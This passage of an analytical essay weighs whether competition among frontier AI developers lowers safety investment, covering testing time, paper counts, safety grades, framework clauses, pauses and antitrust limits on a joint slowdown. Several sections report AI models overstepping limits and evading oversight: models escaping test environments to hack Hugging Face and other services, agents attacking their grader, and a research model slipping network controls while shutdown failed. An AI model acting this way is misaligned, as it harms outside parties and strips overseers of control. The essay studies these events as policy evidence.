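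With only one week of data, nobody can tell whether the safety share has been rising or falling. Anthropic expects its measurements would change if developers agreed to slow down together, which implies that competition affects at least some of those measurements. It does not say whether the safety share would rise.

### Staff

For its index, the Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical employees worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their teams but gave no numbers. Only the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, gave a number, reporting a team of at least ten that works on the safety of current products rather than longer-term research.

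Departures are better documented than headcounts. In August, Fortune (2024) named eleven researchers who had left OpenAI that year, including Leike and two co-founders, Sutskever and John Schulman. The list doesn't show how many researchers stayed or how many replacements OpenAI hired. When the New Yorker later asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Yet in its answers for the index, OpenAI lists groups working on alignment, control and deception by AI systems, so the company does employ people in this field.

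Staff who leave one developer may continue the same work at another. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks. One company can therefore lose safety staff without changing the industry's total, and the loss may be a sign that developers are competing for such people.

### Testing time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Windows Central notes that the limit applied to both the company's own safety staff and outside groups. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4, but some now had less than a week, and one current tester called the change reckless.

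OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. According to The Decoder, Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten testing without reducing it. A thousand one-hour tests would take about six weeks if OpenAI ran them one after another, but an hour if it ran them all at once. Human testers' search for unforeseen dangers is harder to speed up in this way.

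There was also a dispute about which tests OpenAI ran. It had given GPT-4o extra training for one biological task to find out how dangerous the model could become, but it published no such result for its newer models. In its answers for the 2026 index, OpenAI said it had also skipped this kind of test for GPT-5.5 because it keeps that model's weights private and thought testing a version trained without the usual refusals was enough. It did run the test on an open-weight model, which anyone can retrain.

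A former employee also complained that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of its models and then released slightly different ones. OpenAI maintained that the versions were nearly identical.

The index has a more recent comparison, but it covers only outside testers. Two developers reported that the longest continuous access they gave an outside group before release was two to three weeks. That is longer than the shortest periods in 2025, but much shorter than the six months for GPT-4.

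Time before public release is also becoming a weaker measure of caution, because developers use new models internally first. OpenAI reported for the index that outside groups finished their tests only after its staff had started using the model widely. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of GovAI warns that models inside the companies may have had little safety testing. A longer wait before release would not have stopped Anthropic's models from breaking into three companies' systems, which happened during tests that Anthropic ran without its usual safety monitoring.

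### Published research

Of these measures, only the number of published papers is available for several developers over several years. The Future of Life Institute counts papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, and excludes those on improving capabilities or reducing hallucinations.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
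| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The institute found no such papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. These companies may still spend money on safety, since Z.ai has a safety team and a developer may keep its findings private. Papers also vary greatly in cost, but a short report on a new test counts as much as a project that occupied twenty people for a year.

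Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies, compiled the list of papers up to July 2025, and the institute added the later ones. If the institute used looser criteria, some of the recent growth may not be real.

### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The index is a broader assessment. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered.

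| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The last column covers plans and research for preventing catastrophes from future systems. The industry as a whole is weakest in this area, which fits the expectation that developers neglect dangers customers cannot see. But the grades are expert judgments about what companies disclose and do, so a company that publishes less can get a lower grade even if it spends the same.

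Changes between editions are also hard to interpret, because the newest edition adds indicators for safety incidents and military use, and the panel gained a member. OpenAI fell to a C with a score of 2.28, only 0.02 below the boundary for a C+. The institute acknowledges that it cannot check most of the companies' claims.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It quickly proved popular, which increased the potential rewards for developers and drew in new competitors. If competition reduces safety investment, OpenAI and its rivals should have invested less in safety afterwards.

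There is hardly any record of developers' safety work before ChatGPT. The count of papers begins in 2023, and the index began later. The six months of testing for GPT-4 are a partial exception. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, so the tests must have started before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI evidently continued them when competition intensified, but it had chosen that long schedule in a calmer market.

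Safety investment seems to have risen rather than fallen after ChatGPT's release. Just over seven months later, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to safety research, though it may never have delivered it. Between 2023 and 2024, OpenAI's output of safety papers rose from 2 to 12, Anthropic's from 7 to 11 and Meta's from none to 5, while Google DeepMind's fell from 13 to 11. The four companies' combined total rose from 22 to 39.

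Other causes could easily explain that growth. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in the same month as OpenAI's promise, and Britain held its AI safety summit that autumn. Google merged its two AI laboratories in April 2023, which could have disrupted research there regardless of what its rivals did. ChatGPT also gave researchers a far more capable kind of system to study and attracted the investment to pay for the work.

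### After DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. It came close to the best American models and seemed to cost much less. The release narrowed the American companies' lead, which in the basic race model should make them less careful. But DeepSeek also published the model's weights and described its methods, and in Gan's model open publication slows developers down. Even a perfect record of what followed would therefore reflect both changes, which may have opposite effects.

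Some data predates R1, and it shows the companies moving in different directions. Anthropic published 11 safety papers in 2024 and 20 in 2025, while OpenAI's count fell from 12 to 9, Google DeepMind's from 11 to 9 and Meta's from 5 to 1. Together, the four companies published 39 in each year. In the first five months of 2026 they published 23, a rate of about 55 a year, and all except Anthropic were ahead of their 2025 pace.

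The paper counts are weak evidence for either view. The three companies that published less fit the race view, and Anthropic fits the opposite view, but a difference of a few papers could be chance, and many papers published in early 2025 describe work finished before R1. The researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 might have published more there had they stayed, and those who joined Anthropic may have added to its count.

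The report of shortened testing does not establish that R1 was the cause, though it appeared less than three months after R1. It compared the newer tests with those for GPT-4, more than two years earlier, and OpenAI could have shortened its tests at any time in between. City AM also names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. OpenAI's safety framework offers clearer evidence of competition's influence. Fortune (2025) reports that, in the same month as the testing report, the company allowed for relaxing its rules if a rival released a similarly dangerous model.

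On the day DeepSeek released R1, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share the results of safety tests on their most powerful models with the government. Any decline in testing during 2025 could be a response to that decision rather than to competition. The deadline for the Seoul commitments came a few weeks later and, at least formally, pushed companies in the opposite direction.

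According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the transparency of the most capable general models declined in 2025 after improving in 2024. Some apparent changes in safety work may therefore be changes in what companies chose to reveal.

### Why the record cannot isolate competition

Rapid growth is the most basic difficulty in interpreting safety spending. Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, at least 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to documents described by Fortune (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's revenue has grown 3.4-fold a year. At that pace, a developer's safety spending can rise several-fold even as its share of the budget falls. The race models mostly predict a lower share or less caution, whereas companies usually point to rising amounts, so the same accounts could be cited in support of either position.

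More dangerous models also give developers a reason to spend more on safety, whether or not they have rivals. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working attacks, some for less than $50. A monopolist with such a model would presumably pay for new safeguards too. Safety spending could therefore rise even if competition kept it lower than it would otherwise have been.

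New laws have a similar effect. Developers must now prepare for safety rules in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, so part of their safety budgets must pay for work that the law requires. The institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as deadlines for complying with such rules approached.

These influences can hide the effect of competition. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers when a strong new rival appears, and 200 a year later. If more dangerous models and new laws would have led it to employ 250 without the rival, competition reduced its safety staff by 50, but if the number would have been only 150, competition added 50. The company's records would show the same growth from 100 to 200 either way.

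Economists usually solve this problem by finding a similar group that the change did not affect, such as the reactors that stayed under price regulation in Hausman's study. Frontier AI has no such group, because the releases of ChatGPT and R1 affected every developer at once and no company has built frontier models without rivals.

Comparing developers with one another doesn't solve the problem either. Google has a large, secure business and Anthropic depends on selling AI, so R1 might have threatened Anthropic more. Anthropic then published more safety research while Google DeepMind published less. But researchers founded Anthropic partly out of concern about safety, so it might have done the same without the threat.

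Companies' own explanations are somewhat useful because managers know what they considered, but managers also have an audience in mind. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. This is good evidence that competition pushes Anthropic to spend on speed, but it doesn't show how much safety work the company would have done without it.

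Better data could help researchers learn more from the next sudden change in competition. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measurements such as its 6 percent figure. If several developers reported the same measure every quarter, with an agreed definition of safety work, researchers could see whether the share changed after a rival's release and whether it changed most at the companies with the most to lose. They would know the starting share, but would still have to account for new laws and more dangerous models.

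## What developers do with their safeguards when rivals advance

Developers sometimes write down how they will respond to rivals, and sometimes cite rivals as the reason for changing a safety policy. These statements are more direct evidence about competition than budgets or paper counts, because the company itself links its safety decisions to its rivals. But a company can also use rivals as an excuse, so its other possible reasons matter too.

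### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's safety framework classes dangerous capabilities as High or Critical and requires safeguards for each level. Since April 2025, it has also covered the case of a rival that releases a system with such a capability but without comparable safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may then lower its own requirements in the same area, but only if it:

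- rigorously confirms what the rival has done;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little if a malicious user can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a rival's model helps with 60 percent of requests for a cyberattack and OpenAI's helps with 1 percent. If the two models fail on unrelated requests, an attacker who tries both gets help 60.4 percent of the time. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until its model helped with 10 percent, that figure would rise to 64 percent. At 50 percent, OpenAI would still be more protective than its rival, but the attacker would get help 80 percent of the time. If the rival's model helps with every request that OpenAI's does, the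 figure stays at 60 percent in all three cases. The condition about overall risk therefore matters most, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

Two developers with this clause could not keep undercutting each other, because each would need stronger safeguards than the other. But safeguards across the industry could still weaken towards the level of the least careful developer. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves its own.

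Rivals can influence a launch even if OpenAI never uses the clause. Whenever its safety advisers decide whether planned safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much this affected a decision.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape", and Fortune reports that the clause drew criticism. Anthropic had adopted a similar provision six months earlier, in the October 2024 version of its framework. Anthropic could lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

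These clauses support the race view, since both companies foresaw that a careless rival might lead them to lower their own requirements. However, the clauses only permit a reduction and are not evidence that either company made one. A developer with no commercial motive might also write such a clause, because a safeguard that blocks honest users and stops few attackers does little good.

An older promise would have the opposite effect. OpenAI's Charter, which Felstead (2025) quotes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. But OpenAI judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, so it can keep competing without clearly breaking the promise.

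### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic changed an actual commitment in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy:

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If a model becomes too capable for its safeguards | Anthropic pauses training until the safeguards catch up | Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone, but would delay if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant |
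| Stronger safeguards for future models | Anthropic commits to them whatever its rivals do | Anthropic separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry |
| If rivals have different safeguards | From October 2024, Anthropic may require less if a dangerous rival has weaker ones | Anthropic tries to match better ones if the cost is similar |

Anthropic gave competition as a reason for its new framework. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The framework adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

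This is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment. Anthropic dropped a promise to delay in the future, but that doesn't show that it cut its safety budget. The new condition for delay resembles the basic race model, in which a developer can take more precautions when it has a larger lead.

Anthropic might have dropped the promise even without rivals, because it had become hard to keep. The company believes that nobody can currently protect a model from the most capable intelligence services. A monopolist that had promised such protection would also have had to stop training or change the promise. Anthropic's other reasons included inconclusive tests of whether a model was dangerous and governments that had become less interested in regulation.

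Four months later, Anthropic instead wrote in an essay that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic argued that pausing alone would only change which company was in front, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

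### Ten days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic has sometimes delayed a release without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In February 2025, shortly before it planned to launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a trial suggested the model might help terrorists make biological weapons. According to Time's profile of the company, Anthropic held the model back for ten days until its staff were satisfied it was safe.

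DeepSeek had released R1 only a month before, so Anthropic delayed when competition was intense. This counts against the strongest form of the race view, in which competition prevents any developer from waiting. But the delay was only ten days, and the framework then in force committed Anthropic to adequate safeguards before release. The case shows that a developer will accept a short delay over a specific danger, but it is little evidence of whether one would accept a six-month delay over a danger that nobody has yet observed.

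### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped work on several advanced models in the summer of 2026, each time after something had gone wrong. In July, it described failures its tests had not covered, which it noticed while staff were using a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

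The best-known failure happened the same month, during a test of OpenAI's models. According to Fortune (2026), the models broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services. Amodei describes a large group of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

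On 18 August, OpenAI confirmed the resulting slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

OpenAI said it paused because of the incident and because of early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical ability in cyberattacks. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI did not mention rivals as a reason to pause or to resume.

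The new precautions also used computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run it. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety work, so safety's share of its research may have risen for a while just because other projects were waiting.

OpenAI had commercial reasons not to slow down. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's revenue rose 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed that it was not catching up with Anthropic. OpenAI still paused frontier model training for two weeks, although a simple race model would predict that a company in this position would take more risks.

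The pause was also less of a setback for OpenAI than it sounds, because the company could slow some of its training and still take business from its main rival. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Astra did reach customers, and Mowshowitz lists its quality among the reasons Anthropic struggled in the third quarter.

OpenAI may have paused for reasons other than a general willingness to put safety before speed. It had just caused a public accident, and another would have been damaging. Its own framework also required more safeguards if Astra reached the Critical level. Liu reports that online commenters suspect companies might use safety to explain training runs that went badly. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out, because they see only the company's account of a paused run. However, the amount of engineering work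 OpenAI describes makes it less likely that the pause was purely an excuse.

The August measures did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, inside OpenAI's 30-minute target, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

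OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It planned to resume after checking its repairs and testing them against simulated attacks. It also abandoned the training run involved and planned to start again with better safeguards. Abandoning the run was a larger sacrifice than pausing it, because the company lost work it had already paid for.

These episodes support a limited version of the race view. OpenAI slowed down after an accident despite competition, but it had not taken all of these precautions beforehand. Before July, for example, it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. Pressure to move quickly may explain that gap, although a company without rivals might also have failed to foresee how its models would behave.

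### The proposal to slow down together

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

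Amodei made a fuller proposal in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were the Hugging Face incident and the growing ability of AI systems to build their successors, which had greatly sped up progress since about the start of the summer. He considered earlier calls for a pause misguided because the models of 2023 were too weak to reveal how advanced systems might fail. Current models have many of the faults researchers need to study, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

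His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step on its own. Amodei wanted the other steps to be joint, so that developers would gain time for safety work without losing their commercial position and the United States would keep its lead over other countries.

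Huamani reports that the heads of the main rivals, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with the proposals on 12 September, the day the essay came out. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, adds that OpenAI's policy chief soon confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

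These responses fit the race models, in which each developer prefers a slower pace if the others slow down too but doesn't want to slow down alone. However, agreeing publicly is easy, and none of the four companies had accepted a specific limit on its speed.

Anthropic was more explicit in its prospectus for investors. Mowshowitz concludes from it that the company will accept the outside evaluators on its own, but thinks the rest of the plan is useful only if the whole industry joins. Anthropic was therefore willing to act alone where this would delay it only slightly, but wanted a common rule where acting alone could make it lose its lead. A company that sincerely wanted to reduce the risk might make the same choice, but so might one that wanted to appear responsible without giving up much.

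In November, Amodei followed the essay with an outline for legislation that would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and control the pace of frontier AI more generally. By then, Anthropic had started working with its evaluators, and Amodei described the company's voluntary actions as first steps towards following the outline. He still opposed stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

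### The terms of the White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies' commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

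The Accord makes these investments less of a competitive disadvantage, because the main American rivals have promised to make them at about the same time. But, as Gan points out, it sets no penalties and leaves each company free to choose its speed. It deals more with safety spending than with delay, although the race models give more reason to worry about delay.

The Accord also isn't clear evidence of a race to the top. Trump had rejected calls for regulation only weeks before, so companies may have signed to stay on good terms with the government or to avoid stricter rules.

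### Why a joint pause may be illegal

An agreement to slow down would also be subject to American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason, but they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. As Felstead explains, an agreement among competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause could look very much like one.

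The risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers pause work on similar models. They describe four versions:

| What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Public pressure on each developer | Low, because each decides for itself |
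| An agreement among developers | High, because a court may see a limit on production |
| A shared auditor whose tests can trigger a pause for several developers | Lower, but one company's failed test still restricts another |
| A law | Mostly disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

According to Felstead, who assessed these risks, a pause works better if developers make firm commitments, notify one another, check compliance and punish anyone who cheats, but these features also help prove that the developers made an agreement. One of the Fudenberg and Koh models described earlier makes this conflict more serious, because in it a slower pace is easier to keep when developers can see one another's progress.

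A court might not accept safety as a defense even if it weighed benefits against harms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because a catastrophe could harm many people who have no dealings with them. But defending a case could take years, and a company that lost would owe three times the damages.

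Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google six days after Amodei's essay appeared. Stan reports that the subscribers' case rests almost entirely on public statements and news reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' responses as acceptance. They argue that the companies knew the legal risk, because Amodei had suggested a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations and Altman had replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

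The subscribers argue that an agreement among the companies would give customers less value for their money and replace each company's own responsibility with a private deal. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are false, and Huamani reports that they don't object to any company slowing down by itself. Their argument is a legal form of the view that competition makes companies behave responsibly. It is less convincing for dangers that customers cannot see or that fall on other people.

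### The case against an exemption

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building barriers that keep new competitors out. Opponents of the exemption suspect that the developers want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse", although they accept the need for safety talks and propose a way to organize them. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies work together without antitrust limits.

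Developers could profit from slowing down together. Each would have less need to buy chips and train new models just to keep up, and subscribers might keep paying the same price for products that improved more slowly. The leading company would also keep its lead more easily. All four companies welcomed the proposal, but that does not refute this suspicion, because every member of a cartel expects to benefit.

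Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, directs the objection at Anthropic. He believes Amodei's fears are sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt tests and audits it already uses. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf wants the government to enforce existing law more aggressively and warns against letting the industry design its own oversight.

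Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside a developer would stay independent. If developers paid them well, the evaluators would depend on the companies they were judging. If they earned much less than the developer's employees, many would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. Amodei points out that banks also have supervisors working inside them, but Karpf replies that banks accept them because the government can punish a bank that refuses.

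These arguments are stronger against audits than against speed limits. Audits could help large companies keep out small ones, because much of the cost is the same for both. A $20 million audit would cost 0.04 percent of the revenue of a developer that earned $50 billion, but 20 percent of the revenue of one that earned $100 million. Speed limits are a less effective barrier because outsiders could catch up if only today's leaders slowed down, and the best open-weight developers are already only months behind. A slowdown would protect the leaders much better if the law also applied to these outsiders.

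The timing also counts against the idea that Anthropic raised the issue only to protect its lead. Felstead's 2025 paper quotes Anthropic's 2024 request for guidance on how developers could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Anthropic was then much smaller than OpenAI and had no lead to protect. However, the request was for guidance rather than an exemption, so it doesn't settle what the companies wanted in 2026.

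Developers' self-interest also doesn't show that the danger is false. The models of a shared catastrophe imply that a selfish developer would ask for a common rule if the danger were real, though it might also ask for one just to reduce competition. How the companies use the extra time would be better evidence of their motives. Studying failures and letting outsiders check the results would fit a concern about safety, while slowing down without doing more safety work would look more like a cartel.

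### Room for cooperation under existing law

Developers can cooperate on many kinds of safety work without agreeing to slow down. Felstead's 2025 paper lists joint testing, sharing accident reports, developing technical standards and pooling computing power for safety research. Some of this already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members voluntarily share information. These activities carry some legal risk if companies reveal sensitive business plans, but they do not directly limit what customers can buy.

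Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action can discourage useful cooperation. He wants Congress or regulators to define which kinds of cooperation are legally safe, using existing rules for information sharing and joint research as a guide, but does not want a general exemption from antitrust law for developers. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer, similarly thinks current law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

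Most of the antitrust experts whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many welcomed official guidance. One recalled that industries have often used safety to justify standards that reduced competition. Several suggested that the Justice Department could review a specific plan in advance and tell the companies whether it expected to object. The Chamber, a business lobby, quotes the experts anonymously and doesn't say how many gave each answer, so its summary is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

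Guidance would help most with testing and information sharing, but it would leave developers exposed to lawsuits if they agreed on a slower pace. Felstead notes that state prosecutors don't have to follow federal enforcement policy and that consumers can still sue. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would therefore not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at the same danger point would mostly remove this problem. It would also meet some of the critics' objections, because the government would set the limit instead of the companies. The subscribers suing the developers do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation. One of the Chamber's experts prefers regulation to an exemption because the major developers have already shown that their incentives do not make frontier AI safe. Karpf's warning would still apply, since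 the largest developers would try to influence how Congress wrote the law.
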